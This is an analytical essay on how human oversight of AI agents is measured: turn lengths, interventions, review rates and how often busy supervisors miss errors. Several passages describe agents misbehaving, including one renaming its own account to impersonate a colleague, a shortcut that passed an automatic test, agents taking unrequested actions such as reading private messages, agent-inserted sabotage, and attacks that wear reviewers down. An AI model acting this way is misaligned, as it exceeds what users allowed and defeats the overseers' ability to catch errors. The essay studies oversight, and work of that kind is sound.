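An agent's running time and step count can both be poor measures of how much it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent: it renamed its own account to match the colleague's name, and it sent the question to the wrong person. It then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80, so a long run may indicate trouble.

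Counting interventions also leaves out how much the person did each time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention. Its "frequency" is the number of interventions relative to the total number of steps, and its "intensity" is the person's steps divided by the agent's. If an agent takes 80 steps and a person takes over twice for 10 steps each time, the frequency is 2 per 100 steps and the intensity is 25%. The paper's handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work, so a low rate would mean that people often finish the job themselves.

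### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured turn length across all interactive use of Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

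The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic takes this as evidence that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users came to trust the tool, gave it harder tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. It suggests that the later fall may have happened because the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. These explanations are hypotheses, and a change in who uses the product can move the 99.9th percentile in either direction even if no individual supervises differently.

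Data from companies that use Jellyfish's engineering-analytics software give similar results for spring 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median duration of 1 minute for Claude Code, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The method adds one minute to every duration, so 1 minute is the lowest possible value and the median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

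The median gives a two-hour turn no more weight than a ten-second one, so a median of under a minute suggests close supervision even if long turns make up much of the agents' running time. In Jellyfish's data, the longest 5% of turns account for more running time than the shortest half. Its percentiles imply that, out of 1,000 turns, the shortest 500 would add up to at most 500 minutes and the longest 50 to at least 650.

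Some of this time is idle. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that spent over three hours waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output.

Jellyfish also reports that 83% of the turns in its longest group had low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30% of the time. Among the shortest 90% of turns, the share was 9%. Much of this difference may come from turn length alone, since someone who types for one minute is active for half of a 2-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. The measure also seems to depend on typing, in which case a user who watched the whole run without typing would count as inactive.

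### Running time and the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than how long the model runs. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

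A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail at about half of tasks that long, so the horizon doesn't show how long people can safely leave the model alone. Jellyfish confuses the horizon with safe unattended time when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours by the end of 2026.

Anthropic warns against directly comparing turn lengths with METR's time horizons, but its study still sets them side by side. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison is weak evidence for this because METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences, and a user who needs work to be right 95% of the time has good reason to step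 in long before a model's 50% horizon. Records of interventions and success within the same product are more relevant.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval instead of the default setting in about 20% of Claude Code sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

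Anthropic's explanation is that interrupting the agent takes the place of approving each action. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop a mistake while the agent is working. On this reading, the extra interruptions are evidence that experienced users are still monitoring the agent.

An interruption shows that someone was present, but it often has nothing to do with an error. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user provided missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt only about 3% of turns to add context or correct something.

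The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Users may have watched those turns and found nothing wrong, or they may have been doing something else. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who disliked working with the agent probably stopped long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users may have trusted it more from the start.

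Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of the time it stops to request approval or confirmation. These questions help an operator with several agents, because an agent that has stopped is easy to notice. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

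Anthropic also studied how other companies use its models through the interface for building their own agents. It analysed individual tool calls, each a single use of a tool. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, though mistakes may be hardest to spot on complex tasks.

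### What Anthropic's samples leave out

Each of the study's two data sources lacks something the other has. The Claude Code data include whole sessions, but they come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programmers can run and test code, so an agent's mistakes are easier to catch there than in law or medicine. The customer data cover many more uses, but Anthropic can't link separate calls into sessions, so the study can't measure turn lengths or interventions per session from them.

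The customer sample consisted of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls. An agent that makes 1,000 calls to finish a job is therefore 100 times as likely to appear as one that makes 10. The sample reasonably describes the volume of agent activity, but it doesn't show what share of deployed agents have human oversight.

Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. It found a human in the loop in 73% of calls and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80%. It classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Where Anthropic could check the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The percentages for human involvement are therefore upper bounds on what the logs contain, though the logs would not show any later review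 by a customer's staff.

None of these data show how many errors users missed. Anthropic nevertheless advises regulators against requiring approval of every action, and suggests asking whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The shift towards automatic approval shows that experienced users find constant approval inconvenient, but not that oversight was just as good without it. Anthropic sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in whether regulators require approval.

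### Interventions per session

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence than turn length that agents needed less help, because success would probably have fallen if staff had stopped paying attention. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that neither the user nor Claude noticed would count as a success.

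The average number of interventions per session also depends on how long sessions last. If a typical session had shrunk from 54 minutes to 20, a fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 would mean that people went from intervening every 10 minutes to every 6. Anthropic's study doesn't relate the number of interventions to session length.

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the Zafin AIOS system, reports that agents working on banking software needed an average of 2.9 human interventions per request, with a median of 2. The average differed little between two codebases, at 3.0 and 2.6, but requests took an average of 6.7 work cycles in the first and 9.4 in the second. Dividing the averages gives roughly one intervention every 2.2 cycles in the first and every 3.6 in the second, a larger difference than in interventions per request.

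Agents still need human intervention on harder tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would need to do them. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one intervention. The success rate for these tasks therefore measures agents and people working together, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures a model working alone.

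### How the user changes the interval

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) followed up the earlier study with data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off about 10 actions.

Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (such as what to build) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to carry out the plan). Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The number of steps before an intervention therefore depends partly on how much the user has delegated.

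The number of actions an agent takes per message also depends on how well the user knows the subject. Each message led to about 5 actions when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. Anthropic rated expertise on a five-point scale. Each step up the scale added 9% to the number of actions, after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Four steps add about 41%, whereas the unadjusted gap between 5 and 12 is 140%. Much of the gap therefore reflects differences in these other factors.

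Longer runs didn't come with worse results. After similar adjustments, novices reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate or greater expertise. An expert may write clearer instructions, so the agent can do more before it needs another instruction. Robot experiments similarly found that fan-out depends on the operator as well as the machine.

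However, the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the results. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A session that went badly for other reasons might therefore have made the user look less expert.

The follow-up also excludes non-interactive use, such as agents that a script or schedule starts without anyone in the conversation. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Long intervals between interventions matter most in these cases, but neither of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code measures them.

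### Limits that developers build in

In many business systems, the developer decides in advance how many steps an agent can take on its own. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47%, for fewer than five.

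These percentages come from the 60 respondents who answered that question. The survey received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events, online networks and professional contacts, and advise against treating the results as fixed estimates for all agents. The data date from April to November 2025, so typical limits may have changed since.

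A ten-step limit differs from an average of ten actions in Claude Code. The limit is usually deliberate, set because tasks are complex, plans are unpredictable or users won't wait. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a predefined workflow. For example, one system that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and then identifies risks. The survey also let respondents decide what counted as a step, and one step could be a short database search or a long analysis.

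The person at the end of those steps isn't always a trained supervisor. Company employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. A customer who answers a chatbot's question has intervened, but may not know whether the previous nine steps were correct.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a second model to score each answer. They sent low-scoring answers to an expert and had people check a random sample of the rest. How much effort this saves compared with having experts check every answer depends on how well the scores separate good answers from bad ones.

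### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this separation matters by testing 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The rule was to accept a verdict if the stated confidence reached a threshold and otherwise send it to a person.

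The accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of these accepted cases that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target.

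Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the first half of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted whether it was right. On the test cases, overall accuracy with review was 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. Solving the formula for a gives an accuracy on unreviewed cases of about 78% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 needed less review and still made fewer errors when working alone.

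The difference affects how many clinicians are needed, which a company would miss if it chose between the models on accuracy alone. If a clinician could review 30 cases a day, one clinician would be enough for about 77 cases a day from GPT-5.4 or 101 from Sonnet 5.

The review percentage at one accuracy target can still mislead, because some systems use only a few confidence values. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave far more accuracy than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

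A more serious limitation is that no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Reviewers would get the cases in which the system was least confident, so these may be harder than average. Studies of missed errors would have to test whether a busy reviewer can reach 80%.

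### How often people steer or review code

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In breaking down this figure, Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, as of September, AI had completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge new code were "fully autonomous".

The two large percentages are compatible because an agent can write all the code for a change while a person tells it what to do. A change counted as "fully autonomous" if it involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so it could still include two. A typical Claude Code session, with about four turns, would not qualify. The 88.1% also covers very different amounts of human work, which according to Huxiu ranged from setting the direction to correcting the agent repeatedly and rewriting central parts by hand.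 The figure measures how often people took part but not how much time they spent.

Steering an agent while it works is different from checking the result afterwards. Amplifying, which tracks agents' work on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that 45.5% of the agent-proposed changes accepted by larger or more popular projects in July and August 2026 had a human reviewer. The sample included only 268 changes, so the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points either way. The person who started the agent may also have checked the code before submitting a change that has no listed reviewer, and a listed reviewer may not have read the code carefully.

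### How many agents people run at once

OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's. A workday here is 8 hours, so the agents ran for about 25 hours for each day that a person worked. That averages three agents at a time if they all ran during the person's working hours, but only one if their work was spread evenly over day and night. Anthropic's figure of six agent hours per employee hour is ambiguous in the same way.

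People also vary widely around the average. The median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while one at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. A few people probably run many agents while others run one or two.

OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at the same time, and reports that the number is increasing. This measure is closer to a machine-to-operator ratio, but it uses each researcher's highest count for the day, which may last only a minute. It also includes sub-agents, so a researcher who starts one agent that starts three others counts as running four, even if the researcher deals only with the first.

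The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of how many agents one person could handle. If each agent works for 45 seconds and the user needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is 45/30 + 1 = 2.5. With 27-minute turns and 5 minutes for each reply, it is 6.4. The reply times are invented, and turn length measures how long agents ran without help, which may be longer than they should have.

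Longer turns may also produce more work to check. Jellyfish found that long turns with little supervision added an average of about 11,800 net lines of code. Even at 20 lines a minute, reading them all would take almost ten hours. If a person had to do that, the interaction time would be several times as long as even a 94-minute turn, and fan-out would be only slightly above one. Some of those lines may come from files nobody needs to read, however, and tests can replace part of the checking.

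### Microsoft's human-agent ratio

Microsoft proposed that companies manage a "human-agent ratio" in *The Year the Frontier Firm Is Born* (2025), which draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. Setting the ratio means working out how many agents a role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. A company with too few agents per person would miss out on useful work, while too many would give people more decisions than they could handle well.

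Microsoft gives no formula for the right ratio. Even to calculate its current ratio, a company would have to decide which agents to count, which people count as guiding them, and over what period. Suppose a programmer opens two sessions that each start five sub-agents, and does this six times a day with new agents each time. At any one time, the programmer has 2 agents if we count only those they instruct directly, or 12 if we include the sub-agents. If we count every agent started that day, the total is 72. A hospital's robots are easier to count because the same ten machines are there all day.

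A formula for the right number of agents per person would also need the accuracy the task requires and, like fan-out, each agent's neglect time and interaction time. These vary from task to task, so a single ratio for a company or profession would mean little. Chatrath and colleagues' review percentages are closer to a usable figure because each applies to a particular task, target accuracy and assumed standard of human review.

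## Whether busy supervisors catch the errors

People who supervise automation miss many of its errors, especially when they have other work to do and the automation behaves predictably. Experiments with AI agents have found similar lapses, even among people overseeing a single agent. Researchers know much less about how the share of errors people catch changes as one person supervises more agents.

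### Two fleets with the same record

The number of interventions depends on how many errors the machines make and how many of those errors the operator notices. If operators intervene only to correct errors, then:

intervention rate = error rate × detection rate

Suppose the robots in one hospital make one error every 10 hours, and their operator catches every error. In a second hospital, the robots make five errors every 10 hours, and the operator catches one of them. Both hospitals record one intervention every 10 hours, but the second operator misses four errors.

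With d for the detection rate:

missed errors = intervention rate × (1 − d) / d

For the second hospital, this gives 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log gives the intervention rate but not the detection rate, which has to come from another source.

Better supervision can also make the log look worse to a manager who treats a low number of interventions as a sign of quality. If the second hospital trains its operator to notice half of the errors, interventions rise from 1 to 2.5 every 10 hours, while missed errors fall from 4 to 2.5.

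Operators sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell real problems from harmless variation. An operator who stops a robot at the slightest doubt will catch more errors but also interrupt more deliveries that were going well. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms, since an operator could detect 100% of errors by stopping every robot.

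### Predictable automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice when an automatic monitoring system fails. Forty people used a computer flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for the others.

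After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. Because the comparison was between constant and changing reliability, it doesn't show that people always watch a better system less closely.

People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and changes in the system's reliability made no difference. This matters for the machine-to-operator ratio because an operator who is helping one robot has less attention for the others. It also suggests that limiting the number of robots won't be enough if the operator must answer the phone and order supplies as well.

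People can also stop checking the automation's proposals, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes research by Dunlap and colleagues in which an operator had to accept, reject or replace each plan that software proposed for combat drones. In one experiment, operators had slipped into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", so the drones attacked more non-targets when the level of automation was higher.

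The same article suggests that automation bias helps explain why the Patriot missile operators didn't veto firing on two friendly aircraft. It cites laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable. But the displays were so poor that a careful operator might also have agreed with the computer, and it's therefore unclear from this case how much of the failure came from inattention. The operators also had only 15 seconds to decide, so one who spent the first 10 on another alert would have had 5 left.

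### Too little to do

Giving an operator fewer machines doesn't always improve attention. Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Parasuraman and colleagues found no such problem when monitoring was the only task, perhaps because their sessions lasted only half an hour.

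AI agents leave people with similar stretches of idle time. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another became less attentive once the system seemed to be doing a good job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

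### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If the same rates applied to checking an agent's work, making the agent more accurate would reduce missed errors, but by proportionally less than it reduced total errors. Cutting the share of results with errors from 10% to 1%, a tenfold drop, would cut the share with errors the reviewer missed from 1.6% to 0.3%, about a fivefold drop.

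Some of these misses come from answering too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tested harder pictures resembling X-rayed luggage, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button may therefore help with hasty approvals but not with errors the reviewer never saw.

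These experiments tested quick visual searches. Checking code or a legal document takes longer and requires reasoning, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for people supervising AI agents.

### Confident programmers and silent defects

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, and the checks passed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

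Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results; one other task had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for faulty code as for corrected code, so asking these programmers how sure they were would not have revealed which code was faulty.

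One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
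| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a rule requiring people to "review" the agent's work would have changed little. Many ran tests or asked the agent to check itself without working out what could be wrong.

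Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. As a rough illustration, suppose these are the interaction times and each agent works alone for 20 minutes. Under the basic fan-out formula, an operator who missed the defects would appear able to handle 4.4 agents, and one who fixed them only 2.9.

Participants who fixed a defect also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, which a measure based on typing would count as inactivity.

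The share of silent defects that participants fixed also rose with their skill in the programming language, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect.

A recent failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks differed, but it fits the finding that people noticed more failures when a system's reliability kept changing.

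The 39% figure probably doesn't apply to programmers in general. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than most people would expect at work, and rarer defects might be harder to catch. On the other hand, one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Most importantly, participants oversaw only one agent at a time, so the study shows that supervisors can miss errors without being overloaded, but it doesn't measure how much worse they would do with five.

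*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring program gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, a visible failure blocked participants from continuing until the checks passed. A warning that people can dismiss may have much less effect than one that blocks them.

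### When the result looks right

Some errors don't show in the final result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

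This example also shows that a detection rate depends on what someone decides to count as an error. A reviewer who cared only about the number would find nothing wrong, but a scientist would object because the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked a simple graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines on the graph don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and catches some serious mistakes. But one programming language the agents use counts from zero and another from one, which can shift every label by one video frame. When that happens, the graph still looks plausible and the program runs without an error message.

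Passi and Singh studied a team that was testing agents, so their examples show what kinds of error people can miss, but not how common those errors are. Reviewing an agent's method can take a lot of reading. In one case they describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The log contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an average speed of 238 words a minute.

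The timing of errors makes a final check even less effective. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Typically, the original error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In a one-hour run, the error would occur after 11 minutes and the failure would become visible 40 minutes later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it.

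A person who knew where to look might have used that evidence. But Wang and colleagues had an AI model identify the errors in runs already known to have failed. It would be harder to find the same clue during a live run, among many irrelevant ones.

### Approval as a habit

Frequent approval requests could make people decide by reflex, as happened in the drone experiment. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of the software practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The paper also cites a report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. That rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, since most of the requests may be sensible.

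Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine even though the script could contain any code, so reading the request carefully may not help the user judge it.

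Attackers may also exploit approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Such attacks would make the most serious errors the hardest to notice.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in 11,429 GitHub reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

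Yu and colleagues consider several other explanations. The proposed changes stayed about the same size. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the code more should still have inspected it as thoroughly. This is the weakest step in their argument, because equally careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved. The number of comments, like the number of interventions, depends on both how many problems there are and how many the reviewer notices. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, so the study shows that reviewers'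 behaviour changed, but not that they missed more errors.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because using AI systems erodes the skills needed to supervise them. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet must still take over in the most difficult situations. A programmer who stops writing code may gradually lose the ability to recognise bad code.

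Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, so if tired users approve poor work, later models may learn to produce poor work that wins approval. To prevent this, they recommend pauses built into the software, rotation between supervisors and regular practice at the underlying work.

Their position paper draws mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and of AI chatbots. For agents, the evidence on skill is mixed. Stronger programmers caught more silent defects, which supports the claim that skill matters, but people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. Testing the argument properly would require following the same supervisors for months or years and repeatedly measuring what share of errors they catch.

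### Varying the number of requests or agents

To set a limit on the number of agents per operator, we need to know what share of errors operators catch at different team sizes. Suppose a hospital operator catches 90% of errors with five robots but 60% with ten, and each robot makes one error every 10 hours. Doubling the number of robots would raise interventions from 4.5 to 6 every 10 hours, which looks manageable, but missed errors would rise from 0.5 to 4 over the same period.

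The closest evidence for AI agents comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the group. A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

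| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when shown | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model filters the requests | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fewer requests didn't lead to better decisions. The second group did slightly worse than the first, even though 70% of its requests were for excessive actions, compared with 39% in the first. Research on rare targets might suggest that the higher share would help. The third group did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the requests that followed. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

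The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of requests, because the arrangements differed in other ways. In the third group, people who had forbidden a type of action never saw requests for it, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes may also be too few to cause fatigue. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't requested it. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the order of the groups stays the same.

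Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard for planning work and seeing which of their parallel coding agents needed attention. With it, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. Their sense of control and their success in redirecting agents didn't improve significantly. The experiment didn't measure how many errors they missed.

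Asking fewer questions isn't always better either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mathematically models several agents that share one person's attention. In this model, the best policy is sometimes to ask more often, for example when an agent can keep working on something else and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself.

### Seeded tests in airports

Airports run seeded tests during ordinary baggage screening. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners who raise the alarm then see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it.

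*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used records of these tests to study workload. When bags arrived quickly, screeners detected fewer of the inserted threats after about 10 minutes of work. The study found no similar decline when bags arrived slowly. A limit on AI agents would need this kind of evidence, which relates the pace of real work to the share of errors people catch.

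A single screener's score can be unreliable, however. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining results over long periods. If a screener catches 16 of 20 inserted threats, the score is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The paper also recommends a large and representative collection of images, because some objects are much harder to recognise than others, especially from an unusual angle or in a cluttered bag.

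Inserted images also test only one part of security, so a screener could score well on them while the checkpoint failed in other ways. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests may also improve the performance they measure, since screeners who see threats more often and hear about each miss have more reason to stay alert.

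A company that planted faults to test the supervisors of AI agents could also estimate how many real errors they miss. If the supervisors caught 60% of the planted faults and 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which they missed about 8.

This estimate works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed one silent defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time. If supervisors caught 12 real errors, the estimated total would be 16 if all the planted faults were like the first defect, and 150 if they were all like the second. A company could therefore get a better score by planting obvious faults.

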